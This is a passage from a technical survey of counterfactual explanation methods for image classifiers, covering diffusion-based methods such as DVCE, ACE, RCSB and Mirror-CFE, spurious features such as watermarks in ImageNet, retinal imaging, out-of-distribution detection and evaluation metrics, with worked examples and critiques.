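where $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, and a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from $z_t$. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DVCE uses 200 noise levels but starts at level 100, from a half-noised copy of the original photograph. The rough layout survives, while the details can change. The diffusion model has no class labels, so the push towards the target class has to come from a classifier.

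At each level, the predicted noise gives the average $\mu$ of the possible next, slightly cleaner images. It also gives a guess at the finished picture:

$$\hat x_t=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

For example, if $a_t=0.25$, a noisy pixel value of 0.9 with predicted noise of 0.6 becomes 0.76. The ordinary classifier receives this guess instead of $z_t$ because it has never trained on noisy images.

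The method then computes two gradients with respect to $z_t$. One is a direction $c$ that raises the target class's confidence on $\hat x_t$. The other is the gradient of the distance $d$ between $\hat x_t$ and the original, measured as the sum of absolute changes. Both shift the average before the method draws the next image:

$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\bigl(\mu+\Sigma\,\lVert\mu\rVert_2\,s,\ \Sigma\bigr),\qquad s=0.1\,\frac{c}{\lVert c\rVert_2}-0.15\,\frac{\nabla d}{\lVert\nabla d\rVert_2}$$

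where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step. Dividing each gradient by its length lets the weights 0.1 and 0.15 work for every image and classifier. With an earlier diffusion method, Augustin and colleagues found no single setting that did. But the division also discards information, since a classifier with a very weak preference for the target moves the picture as far as one with a strong preference.

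Diffusion alone does not prevent adversarial examples. When the ordinary network Swin supplied $c$, a picture of a ladybug was classified as a "weevil" with 99% confidence, although the picture had hardly changed.

### The cone projection

DVCE therefore takes the robust classifier's gradient, which usually points to visible features, and bends it towards the ordinary classifier's gradient until the angle between them is at most 30°. Let $g$ be the ordinary classifier's gradient and $r$ the robust one's. If they are already within 30° of each other, the method uses $r$ as it is. Otherwise it takes the part $r_\perp$ of $r$ that is perpendicular to $g$ and computes

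$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{r_\perp}{\lVert r_\perp\rVert_2},\qquad c=\langle u,r\rangle\,u$$

The vector $u$ has length 1 and lies on the edge of the cone, on the side nearest to $r$.

In two dimensions, take $g=(1,0)$ and $r=(1,2)$, which are 63° apart. Then $r_\perp=(0,2)$, $u=(0.87,0.50)$ and $\langle u,r\rangle=1.87$, so $c=(1.62,0.93)$. The denoising step divides $c$ by its length, which gives $(0.87,0.50)$ again. A small step in this direction raises the ordinary classifier's log-confidence 87% as fast as following $g$ would. It raises the robust classifier's log-confidence at a rate of 1.87, compared with 1 along $g$ and 2.24 along $r$. (For gradients more than 120° apart, $\langle u,r\rangle$ is negative and the published formula leads away from the target class. An exact projection would be zero.)

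Real images have far more dimensions: the diffusion model works on pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, or 196,608 values. In a space that large, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If $r=(0,2)$, following $g$ would not affect the robust classifier at all, but the projected direction is still $(0.87,0.50)$. The ordinary classifier therefore supplies the larger part of the step, but for a non-robust network that part may be mostly fine noise. Most of what a person sees could then come from the smaller part, which the robust classifier supplies.

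Augustin and colleagues varied the angle between 1° and 50°, and their results fit this account. At 15° or less, the pictures often showed no features of the target class, while at 30° or more, all of them showed some. The researchers chose 30° to stay as close as possible to the classifier they wanted to explain.

DVCE with the cone projection produced recognisable changes for three accurate ordinary networks. In one example, Swin's confidence that a ringlet butterfly was a monarch was 98% with the projection and 47% without it.

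The numerical comparisons with older methods don't test the projection, because they all used a robust classifier, which doesn't need it. On that classifier, DVCE's pictures were more realistic than those from the $l_{1.5}$ pixel search (an FID of 17.6 against 25.6). Twenty researchers found meaningful features in 62% of DVCE's pictures and 48% of the pixel search's, although DVCE's changes were about twice as large.

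### The systematic test

Väth and colleagues ran DVCE on seven ImageNet classifiers, generating 92,400 pictures in all. Six were a robust network, AlexNet (an early and fairly small network), a UNet classifier trained on noisy images, the large modern networks ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, and SimCLR, which learns most of its features without labels. The seventh was an untrained AlexNet with random weights.

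The main comparison uses 50 photographs from each of six classes, with a closely related target class, such as "leopard" for a cheetah. Väth and colleagues measured validity as usual, then checked how often other classifiers also assigned the altered picture to the target class. These classifiers stand in for human judges, since an adversarial change made for one network often fails to fool others.

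The table gives percentages. Its last two columns average the predictions of AlexNet, the UNet, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, excluding the classifier being explained in that row. They also exclude the robust network because it was used to help make the pictures.

| Classifier explained | Valid, with cone | Valid, without | Others agree, with cone | Others agree, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 84 | 84 | 71 | 71 |
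| AlexNet | 99 | 98 | 40 | 8 |
| UNet | 99 | 95 | 53 | 26 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 95 | 83 | 43 | 10 |
| Swin-L | 90 | 71 | 50 | 15 |
| SimCLR | 45 | 57 | 12 | 2 |
| Random network | 0 | 0 | 19 | 2 |

Without the cone projection, most pictures for ConvNeXt-L reached the target according to ConvNeXt-L, but other classifiers agreed on only a tenth of them, so most were probably adversarial examples. The projection raised agreement to 43%, compared with 71% for the robust network.

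### Which classifier does the picture explain?

The random network has learned nothing, so its gradient contains no information about what a leopard looks like, and a faithful method should not produce meaningful changes. But the other classifiers assigned 19% of its pictures to the target class with the cone projection, compared with 2% without it. Väth and colleagues conclude that the meaningful changes came from the robust classifier.

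The random network never assigned its pictures to the target class, so Väth and colleagues propose discarding any picture that the explained classifier doesn't assign to that class. This check would remove every picture made for the random network, but it would not solve the problem for ConvNeXt-L, which assigns most pictures to the target class even when they contain few of its visible features. With the projection, a picture could combine a leopard's spots from the helper with a faint pattern that changes ConvNeXt-L's decision. The picture would pass the check, and a user would naturally but wrongly conclude that the spots had changed the decision.

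The test also gives evidence that the ordinary classifier matters. All seven rows use the same helper, yet agreement ranges from 12% for SimCLR to 71% for the robust network, and for most trained networks it is at least twice the random network's 19%. The projection also raised Swin-L's validity from 71% to 90%, even though the search no longer followed Swin-L's own gradient, so the helper's features probably increased Swin-L's confidence too. The projection lowered SimCLR's validity, perhaps because SimCLR's gradients often conflict with the helper's, as Väth and colleagues suggest.

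They also confirmed that giving the classifier a denoised guess helps. When the classifier received the noisy image instead, validity fell from 95% to 37% for ConvNeXt-L and from 90% to 35% for Swin-L. Validity hardly changed for the robust network and the UNet, which were both trained on noisy images.

Väth and colleagues argue that low agreement shouldn't count against the method. If other classifiers reject a picture that ConvNeXt-L accepts, ConvNeXt-L may be relying on features that don't define the class, and users should trust it less. This seems right for pictures made without the helper, but when the helper is used, a user can't tell which changes reflect ConvNeXt-L's features, so the picture could make the classifier look more reliable than it is.

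Augustin and colleagues paired each of three ordinary classifiers with three different robust ones. Changing the robust classifier altered the pictures about as little as changing the random seed did, so the explanation doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one robust classifier. But all three robust classifiers were trained to resist the same kinds of attack, so they could well be supplying the same features.

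### Filtering the attack

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, do without a robust classifier. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but places a diffusion model in front of the classifier. The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise to the candidate $x'$ and removes it again, and the attack minimises

$$L\bigl(F_\tau(x'),y'\bigr)+\lambda\,d(x,x')$$

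where $L$ is the classifier's loss for the target class $y'$. Denoising removes the faint patterns that adversarial examples rely on, so the attack has to find changes that survive it. The filter is weak, with 5 noise steps out of 50 on one set of face photographs, because a stronger one would alter the picture too much.

Even this weak filter can change things that have nothing to do with the decision, such as a person's hairstyle. ACE therefore marks the areas where the attack changed the picture most and runs the denoising again. At every step, it replaces everything outside those areas with an equally noisy copy of the original, so the final picture differs from the original only in the marked areas.

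This method uses no second classifier, so it avoids the problem with DVCE's helper. But the diffusion model can still introduce changes that are irrelevant to the classifier's decision. Jeanneret and colleagues report that it reproduces the usual relations between facial attributes. If a classifier responds only to a smile, the diffusion model might also change the cheeks or eyes to match, and a user couldn't tell that only the smile affected the decision.

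The researchers tested two of their explanations on photographs of real people, so the diffusion model could not have caused the results. Many counterfactuals from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed one person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the classifier's decision changed. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of a smile. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised its confidence. The researchers used only a few photographs and chose which explanations to test, but a photograph of a real frown can't contain a hidden pattern introduced by a search.

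ACE works much less well on ImageNet than on faces. More than 99% of its counterfactuals reached the target on faces, but between zebras and sorrel horses only 47% did with one distance measure and 81% with another. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that these classes remain difficult.

### Restricting where the picture may change

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* objects to both DVCE and ACE. In its main example, an earlier method turns a picture of a jay into one of a bulbul, another bird. The bird's head and feathers change, but so do the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. The classifier now labels the picture "bulbul", but nobody can tell which of these changes caused the new label.

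The paper's method, RCSB, restricts changes to a chosen region of the image. It uses a model, related to diffusion models, that learns to fill in missing parts of photographs. Only the chosen region starts out noisy, so the classifier has the rest of the picture from the beginning. As in DVCE, the classifier receives a denoised guess, and the classifier's gradient steers how the region is filled in. The user can draw the region by hand or have another program outline an object. By default, the method estimates how much each pixel contributes to the decision, sums these estimates within small squares and selects the squares with the highest totals.

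The paper compares the methods on three pairs of ImageNet classes, converting images in both directions. The table gives the FID, which is lower for more realistic images.

| Classes | ACE ($l_2$) | DVCE | RCSB, 10% of the picture | RCSB, whole animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 67.7 | 33.1 | 8.0 | 32.8 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 74.1 | 46.9 | 17.2 | 37.2 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 107.3 | 46.6 | 23.0 | 52.0 |

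RCSB looks far better than DVCE when it is allowed to change only a tenth of the picture, but the other 90% is still the original photograph, which by itself lowers the FID. The published version of the paper acknowledges that this may skew the comparison. When the region covers the whole animal, RCSB and DVCE score about the same on two of the three pairs, though the smaller number of images in that test may also have raised RCSB's scores. RCSB reached the target more reliably, with success rates of 95% to 100% in both versions, while DVCE reached it in only 58% of cases for zebras and horses.

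Limiting changes to chosen regions of an image helps show which changes are sufficient or necessary. For one photograph of a cat, putting a tiger's colouring on either the paws or the snout was enough for the classifier to label it "tiger", so neither change was necessary. An unconstrained picture with both changes could not have shown this.

The paper goes further and claims that such pictures support causal conclusions about the classifier's reasoning. They do show that something inside the region changed the decision, since everything outside it stayed the same. But the search can still add a faint pattern inside the region, such as on a cat's paw, and the classifier in the main experiments was an ordinary network, not a robust one.

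In one test, the paper paired photographs at random with irregularly shaped regions covering 10% to 20% of the picture. These regions often missed the pixels most important to the classifier, but the search still reached the target in 88% to 97% of cases. The paper presents this as evidence of the method's versatility, but it is also a reason to read a success cautiously, because even a poorly chosen region is usually enough. Comparing each result with results from random regions of the same size in the same photograph would show whether the chosen region stands out.

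The published version also notes that these counterfactuals do not show how interactions between objects affect a decision, and that there is no ground truth for checking the explanation.

### Starting from the classifier's own features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, choose the change inside the classifier before they make a picture. Most image classifiers turn a photograph into a list of features $h$ and compute the logits from it with a linear formula. The boundary between the original class and the target class is therefore flat in feature space. If $w$ is the target's weights minus the original class's weights, and $b$ the same difference for the constants, the method moves the features straight towards the boundary and through it:

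$$h_k=h-2k\,\frac{w^\top h+b}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

At $k=0.5$ the features reach the boundary, and at $k=1$ they reach the mirror image of the starting point, which gives the method its name, Mirror-CFE. (The published formula divides by the length of $w$ only once, which is correct only when that length is 1.)

Suppose the target's logit starts 2 below the original class's. If we consider only these two classes, the confidence in the target starts at 0.12 and rises to 0.50 at $k=0.5$, 0.73 at $k=0.75$ and 0.88 at $k=1$. Every picture in the sequence thus has an intended confidence, and a user can watch the picture change as $k$ grows.

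A generator network turns the features $h_k$ into a picture. It is trained to make pictures that look real and that produce the intended features and confidence when passed through the classifier, which never changes. For larger images, the features alone gave blurry results, so the generator also receives finer detail from the classifier's earlier layers.

Chowdhury and colleagues measure faithfulness by how closely the picture reproduces the intended features and confidence. Altmeyer's unfaithfulness instead measures the distance to samples from the classifier's own model of the target class. Chowdhury and colleagues report their measure only for Mirror-CFE, because the other methods have no intended features to compare with, so it can't show that Mirror-CFE is more faithful than those methods.

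A close match to the original picture doesn't rule out hidden patterns either. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained the generator simply to keep its output close to the original, it began to produce adversarial examples. They replaced that requirement with one that keeps distances between pictures roughly in proportion to distances between their features.

To check for hidden patterns, Chowdhury and colleagues blurred each counterfactual and measured how often the classifier still assigned it to the target class. On handwritten digits, 99% of Mirror-CFE's pictures passed this test, compared with 79% for the best older method and 74% for an ordinary adversarial attack. On microscope pictures of blood cells, the adversarial attack also scored 99%, so passing the test there doesn't show that a change is meaningful. The researchers describe some of their own pictures from just past the boundary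 as adversarial, including their blood-cell example, even though 99% of such blood-cell pictures passed.

The experiments cover digits, clothing, blood cells and faces, all with one family of networks. Mirror-CFE has the advantage of starting from the classifier's own decision boundary without a robust helper. It is unclear whether it would work on ImageNet, where ACE struggled and DVCE needed a helper.

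## What counterfactuals have shown about classifiers' decisions

Let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ a valid counterfactual, meaning one that the classifier assigns to the target class $t$. Then, whichever method produced $x'$, it lies on the other side of a decision boundary from $x$, $x'-x$ is a direction that leads there, and the nearest input with a different label is at most $\lVert x'-x\rVert$ away from $x$.

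The straight line between the two images usually gives a tighter bound. Define

$$g(s)=f_t\bigl(x+s(x'-x)\bigr)-\max_{k\ne t}f_k\bigl(x+s(x'-x)\bigr)$$

which is the target logit's lead over its best rival at a fraction $s$ of the way along the line. The lead is negative at $s=0$ and positive at $s=1$. Logits change continuously, so it must be zero somewhere in between, and ten rounds of halving the interval locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length. If a counterfactual at distance 3 has a crossing at $s=0.4$, the boundary is at most 1.2 away. This check is worthwhile after a search with a fixed budget, which keeps changing the picture after the decision has flipped.

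The search gives no matching lower bound because it may have missed a closer counterfactual. Only a proof that covers the whole ball could rule that out.

A counterfactual also doesn't show the boundary's shape elsewhere. Suppose an image has two features, $u$ and $v$, both starting at 0. One classifier assigns it to the target class if $u\ge1$, and another if $u\ge1$ or $v\ge1.2$. The nearest counterfactual for both is $u=1,\ v=0$. It shows that raising $u$ is enough, but not that raising $v$ would also have worked for the second classifier.

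One counterfactual is not enough to support a claim about a whole class, such as "this network treats text as a sign of apples". The same change has to appear in many counterfactuals, and it should then affect decisions on images that the counterfactual search has not altered.

### Watermarks, cages and fingers

When Boreiko and colleagues ran their sparse pixel search on a robust ImageNet network, marks resembling text kept appearing in pictures whose target was "granny smith", a green apple. In one case, the search added such marks to a picture of a bell pepper, and the network classified it as "granny smith" with 94% confidence.

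Almost none of the class's training images contained ordinary text, so the researchers suspected watermarks. They checked the roughly 1,300 training photographs by hand and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. No other class seemed to have so many watermarks of one type. They then added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to test images, without any search, and the classifier labeled the bell pepper "granny smith" with 65% confidence.

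They repeated this across the test set with three networks, two of which had no adversarial training. Precision is the share of images the network labels "granny smith" that do show one, and recall is the share of granny smith images that it labels correctly. Each cell gives the percentage without the watermark, then with it.

| Network | Overall accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5 → 50.4 | 61.1 → 43.8 | 73.3 → 70.0 |
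| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0 → 62.3 | 90.3 → 53.2 | 93.3 → 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6 → 84.1 | 90.3 → 68.3 | 93.3 → 93.3 |

The large drop in precision involves few pictures. All the percentages are consistent with a test set containing 30 Granny Smith apples. If that is right, the number of other pictures wrongly labelled "granny smith" rose from 14 to 27 for the robust network, from 3 to 22 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and from 3 to 13 for EfficientNet. Assuming 30 pictures in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each increase is less than one picture in a thousand. Most of the lost accuracy must therefore have come from pictures wrongly given other labels. Boreiko and colleagues point out that the watermark's lines resemble bows, safety pins and reels.

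The counterfactuals revealed a real association with the watermark, which is also present in networks that weren't used in the search. But the watermark seldom determines the classification by itself. Adding other text of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to this watermark.

EfficientNet was trained on both ImageNet and a private collection of 300 million images. Boreiko and colleagues infer that the private collection contains the same watermarks as ImageNet. This inference seems weak, because the watermarks in ImageNet alone could explain the result.

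Starting from an image of a coral reef, a search for "tiger shark" produced a shark coming in from the left, while a search for "white shark" produced only a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks include the bars of the diver's protective cage, and drawing bars was apparently an easier way to reach the class than drawing a shark. The researchers found this without starting from photographs of white sharks, as they would have had to with a method that highlights parts of existing images.

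Some counterfactuals for "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up for photographs, contained fingers or faces. People already knew about this artefact, so it serves as a check that the method can recover a known fault. The watermark was the only feature that Boreiko and colleagues tested by adding it to photographs. The evidence for cages and fingers goes no further than the training images.

The choice of distance also affects whether counterfactuals reveal artefacts. All three appeared in counterfactuals under $l_2$, but none appeared under $l_1$.

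### Screening all of ImageNet

These discoveries depended on someone happening to look at the right class. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) screened all 1,000 classes with a related method. It starts from a plain grey image and raises one part of a class's logit instead of the confidence, so it doesn't produce counterfactuals in the strict sense.

To split the logit into parts, they use the features $\phi(x)$ that a robust network computes just before its logits. Multiplying each feature by its weight for class $k$ gives a list $\psi_k(x)$ whose sum, plus a constant, is the logit. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$ along which these lists vary among the class's training images. The logit becomes

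$$f_k(x)=\sum_l\alpha_l(x)+\text{constant},\qquad \alpha_l(x)=s_l\,v_l^\top\bigl(\psi_k(x)-m_k\bigr)$$

where $m_k$ is the average list for the class and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. Each $\alpha_l$ is one component's contribution, and it often corresponds to a subgroup of the training images. For "hummingbird", one component responds to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in 15% of that class's training images.

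For each of the 128 components with the most variance, Auto-PGD searched for the picture with the highest $\alpha_l$ within an $l_2$ distance of 30 from the grey image. The researchers kept the ten components per class whose pictures gave the highest confidence in the class. For each of these components, a person looked at the picture, five training images with high $\alpha_l$, and heat maps of where the component responds. They marked the component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class, the training images all contained that thing, and the heat maps mostly missed the class object.

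This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature harmful if it can trigger the class when the class object is absent. To test this, they collected real photographs that showed the feature without the object. Four ImageNet networks labelled photographs of feeders without birds as "hummingbird", including some that showed another ImageNet class, such as bees on a feeder.

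Like the photographed frown in the tests of ACE, this is stronger confirmation than an altered picture could give. It also shows that ordinary networks share associations first found in a robust one. It doesn't show how often a typical photograph of a feeder would cause the error, because the researchers used the component's score to help find the photographs.

The decomposition also suggests a repair that needs no retraining. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious components $S_k$:

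$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\bigl(\alpha_l(x),0\bigr)$$

Suppose a classifier looks at a picture of a bee on a feeder and gives "hummingbird" a logit of 9, 4 of which comes from the feeder, and "bee" a logit of 7. Subtracting the feeder's contribution lowers "hummingbird" to 5, so the classifier predicts "bee". Neuhaus and colleagues transfer this fix to other networks by finding the direction in each network's features that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$. They report less reliance on the spurious features with almost no loss of test accuracy.

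### Adding and removing disease in pictures of the eye

Counterfactuals can also show whether a classifier of medical images relies on the signs that doctors use. The earlier pixel-space study of diabetic retinopathy suggested that it does, but its "healthy" eyes had unnatural blood vessels painted over the lesions. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), much the same group, returned to the problem with a diffusion model in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*. They trained classifiers on photographs of the back of the eye and on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section.

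They used DVCE's cone projection to combine an accurate ordinary classifier with a robust one, and generated counterfactuals from healthy to diseased and vice versa. The disease was retinopathy in the photographs, and fluid swelling, drusen (deposits under the retina) or abnormal new blood vessels in the scans. The method added or removed the features associated with each disease while preserving the structure of the patient's retina.

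Ophthalmologists and AI researchers then tried to pick the artificial image out of a group. They couldn't with the photographs. The OCT scans looked realistic, but experts identified the artificial ones more often than chance. Ilanchezian and colleagues conclude that the changes are clinically meaningful, because the counterfactuals were as easy to classify as real images.

The study is partly meant to help teach doctors and inform patients, and the results are good for that purpose. They are weaker evidence of what the classifier relies on, because the diffusion model has itself learned what diseased eyes look like. The classifier's training set had 480 photographs of severe or proliferative disease, the two most advanced stages. The diffusion model was trained on these and on 1,521 more from two collections that the classifier was not trained on. About three quarters of the advanced cases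 the diffusion model learned from were therefore not in the classifier's training set.

Counterfactuals also depend on how the classes are defined. One version of the photograph classifier counts mild retinopathy as normal, so a counterfactual towards "normal" may leave some lesions in place. A doctor who expected a completely healthy eye might wrongly conclude that the classifier had missed them.

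Real photographs with only one kind of lesion could settle what the classifier uses. Ilanchezian and colleagues also describe earlier work that gives another reason for caution. A different generative model made counterfactuals for diabetic swelling of the retina, and signs of the target class began to appear before the classifier's decision changed.

### Distance to a counterfactual as a warning sign

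The length of the change can be informative even if nobody looks at the picture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) uses it to detect unfamiliar inputs to ordinary networks without retraining them. The method builds on earlier findings that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to decision boundaries than familiar ones. A plausible reason is that training pushes familiar images away from the boundaries, whereas an unfamiliar image has only some of each class's features and ends up between classes.

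Pixel distance would be a poor measure for this, since an ordinary network has adversarial examples right beside almost every photograph. The reported tests therefore measure distance between the features $h$ just before the logits. For an input with predicted class $\hat y$, the score is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y\ne\hat y}\frac{\lVert c_y-h\rVert_2}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert_2}$$

where $c_y$ is a counterfactual for class $y$, also in the form of features, and $\mu$ is the average over the training images. A low score marks the input as unfamiliar. In the simplest version, $c_y$ is just the nearest training example of class $y$. Another version, NICE, starts from the input and copies over some of that example's values to get a closer counterfactual. On CIFAR-10, the average score in the simple version was 0.32 for familiar photographs and 0.19 for house numbers.

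The table compares the better of the two versions with fDBD, an older detector that uses a fast estimate of the distance to the boundary. "Accepted" is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of familiar ones. All figures are percentages averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images.

| Training data | AUC, counterfactual distance | AUC, fDBD | Accepted, counterfactual distance | Accepted, fDBD |
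|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.50 | 93.16 | 25.80 | 23.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.05 | 81.95 | 13.79 | 51.42 |
| ImageNet-200 | 92.55 | 90.21 | 33.55 | 35.01 |

On CIFAR-10, the new method and fDBD performed about equally well. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the new method's lower overall acceptance rate comes entirely from one set of images, OpenImage-O, where it accepted 1.6% and fDBD accepted 27.2%. Averaged over the other three sets, the new method accepted 44% and fDBD 38%.

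The CIFAR-100 result is surprising because every other detector did worse there than on CIFAR-10. Stoica and colleagues suggest that a hundred classes provide more boundaries to measure. Their follow-up casts some doubt on this, because using only the 25 classes with the highest predicted probabilities barely changed the AUC, which was 96.85.

They also argue that counterfactuals measure the distance to the boundary more precisely than fDBD does. This can't be right for the nearest-example version, which did best on CIFAR-100. The logits are linear in $h$, so a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary between two classes. The distance to a training example on the other side is only an upper bound on this, and they concede that the estimate is coarse. The score probably works so well on CIFAR-100 because of where the real training examples lie.

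The score would also fail on an input whose features were extremely far from all the training data. The nearest example of each class would be about as far away as the average $\mu$, so every ratio would approach 1. That is well above the 0.32 of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, so the detector would accept the input as familiar. The images in these tests don't seem to have been that far from the training data.

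The method can explain a rejected input with little extra work, because it has already found similar training examples. In one demonstration, a network that had learned only the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3, although the 8's features were closer to a training example of a 2. In another, a network labelled an oddly written 5 as a 0, although the nearest training examples were 5s. A person could see that the first digit fits none of the known classes and that the second is a known digit with the wrong label. Both cases were hand-picked, and Stoica and colleagues say that user studies are still needed.

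### Training on counterfactuals to reduce overconfidence

Counterfactuals can also help correct a classifier's confidence. In *Augmentation by Counterfactual Explanation*, Singla, Murali and colleagues (2023) start with a trained classifier that is overconfident near the boundary between classes. They generate realistic images that change gradually from one class to another, then fine-tune the classifier on them with labels that also change gradually.

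A generator network $G(x,c)$ takes an image $x$ and a list $c$ of class probabilities, and returns an altered image that should make the classifier $f$ output $c$. It trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator is also penalized if $f(G(x,c))$ differs from $c$, or if it can't recover $x$ when $c$ is the classifier's original output, $f(x)$. The classifier stays fixed during this stage.

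For a photograph of a cat, the method then draws a probability at random, say 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", generates a matching picture and labels it with those probabilities. The classifier trains for a few more epochs on a mixture of 30% generated and 70% real images. If it outputs 99% "cat" for the generated picture, the cross-entropy is 1.85, compared with 0.67 for the correct 60%, so training discourages extreme confidence on such pictures.

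These labels are somewhat circular. If the generator hit its target exactly, the original classifier would already output 0.6 and 0.4, the gradient of the loss would be zero, and training on the picture would change nothing. Only pictures on which the generator missed its target can correct the classifier. Misses seem likely where the classifier's confidence jumps abruptly from one class to the other, which is also where it needs correcting.

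Singla and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The table shows accuracy before and after applying it, and how well the classifier's entropy identifies ambiguous images and images from classes absent in training. The last column gives the result on absent classes for an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | AUC, ambiguous images | AUC, absent classes | Ensemble, absent classes |
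|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 99.4 → 99.5 | 0.87 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Digits 0 to 6 | 95.7 → 95.4 | 0.96 → 0.86 | 0.86 → 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Faces (young, smiling) | 89.4 → 86.8 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 85.9 → 81.2 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.88 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier tasks, but the loss of almost five points on skin lesions would be hard to accept in a clinic. The scores for ambiguous images are also difficult to interpret. No one had labelled which images were ambiguous, so the researchers used the 5% to 10% that another network was least certain about. A higher AUC therefore means closer agreement with that network, and that agreement fell on the digits.

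The largest gains were on unrelated images, such as celebrity portraits shown to the skin-lesion classifier. Across eight tests, the AUC on such images rose from 0.65–0.95 to 0.92–0.98. These gains come from the discriminator, which rejects images unlike the training data before the classifier's answer is used, so the classifier itself may still be as overconfident about a celebrity portrait as before.

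Singla and colleagues also report that the retrained classifiers resisted three standard attacks better than the originals, although they did not use Auto-Attack, the stronger test that Augustin and colleagues applied to RATIO.

The ensemble did better on absent classes in all four tasks and was also more accurate than the original single network in each. It has to run five networks for every prediction, which Singla and colleagues wanted to avoid.

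## How counterfactuals are checked

The simplest check on a counterfactual is validity. If a counterfactual fails, the search failed, but passing is little evidence that the image looks like the target class. One of the valid 7s that Altmeyer and colleagues made from a 9 still looked like a 9.

The classifier may label an image counterfactual differently once it is saved to a file, because the search uses continuous pixel values and an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels. Rounding moves each value by up to 1/510, so a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, moves a Euclidean distance of at most 0.11. That hardly matters for a counterfactual deep inside the target class, but it could push one that is barely past the boundary back across it.

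A counterfactual's distance from the original input can reveal unnecessary changes. But as a test of quality, distance favours adversarial examples, which flip the decision with the smallest changes. In experiments by Altmeyer and colleagues, closer counterfactuals also tended to be less plausible and less faithful. Distance is therefore most useful for choosing between counterfactuals that have already passed some test of realism.

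### Reconstruction errors

Schut and colleagues considered three ways to measure realism. Human judges give the most direct evidence, but consulting them every time a researcher adjusts the search is too slow. Laugel and colleagues proposed the second way, which is to check whether a path connects the counterfactual to a training example without crossing a decision boundary. This test fills a small ball around the counterfactual with points, which becomes impractical when there are many features. It can also pass unrealistic inputs. In the one-dimensional example, the linear classifier assigns every point between $x=5$ and the real member of B at $x=1$ to class B, so $x=5$ passes.

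The third option uses autoencoders. One trained only on 7s should reconstruct a realistic 7 well and other pictures badly. Write $AE_y$ for an autoencoder trained on the original class, $AE_{y'}$ for one trained on the target class, $AE$ for one trained on all classes, and $\epsilon$ for a small constant that prevents division by zero. The two scores are

$$\text{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-AE_{y'}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-AE_{y}(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon},\qquad \text{IM2}=\frac{\lVert AE_{y'}(x')-AE(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

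and lower is better for both. (The text of the paper describes IM1's denominator as the error of the all-class autoencoder, but the equation uses the original class. For IM2, the printed equation has the original class where the text has the target class, and the text makes more sense.)

IM1 measures which of two classes a picture fits better, not whether it fits either one well. If the target-class autoencoder has an error of 2 and the original-class autoencoder has an error of 8, IM1 is 2/8, or 0.25. A scribble that both reconstruct badly, with errors of 40 and 44, scores 0.91, which is better than the 0.98 that Schut and colleagues report for their own MNIST counterfactuals.

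The researchers tested both scores, IM1 and IM2, before using them. With autoencoders trained on MNIST digits, they scored real MNIST digits from the target class, which are as good as a counterfactual can get, and random images from EMNIST, a related collection that includes handwritten letters. Only IM1 differed significantly between the two groups, so they dropped IM2. IM2 failed even though the test was probably easier than scoring new images, since the real digits came from MNIST's training set, which the autoencoders had probably already learned from.

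### Trust scores

A trust score compares distances to the training data instead of reconstruction errors:

$$T(x')=\frac{\text{distance from }x'\text{ to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance from }x'\text{ to its predicted class}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog is at distance 10 from the nearest training photograph of a dog and 14 from the nearest one of a cat. If the classifier predicts "dog", the score is 14/10, or 1.4. If an attack then adds invisible noise that changes the prediction to "cat", the distances hardly change, but the score becomes 10/14, or about 0.71. The classifier's confidence could be 99% in both cases.

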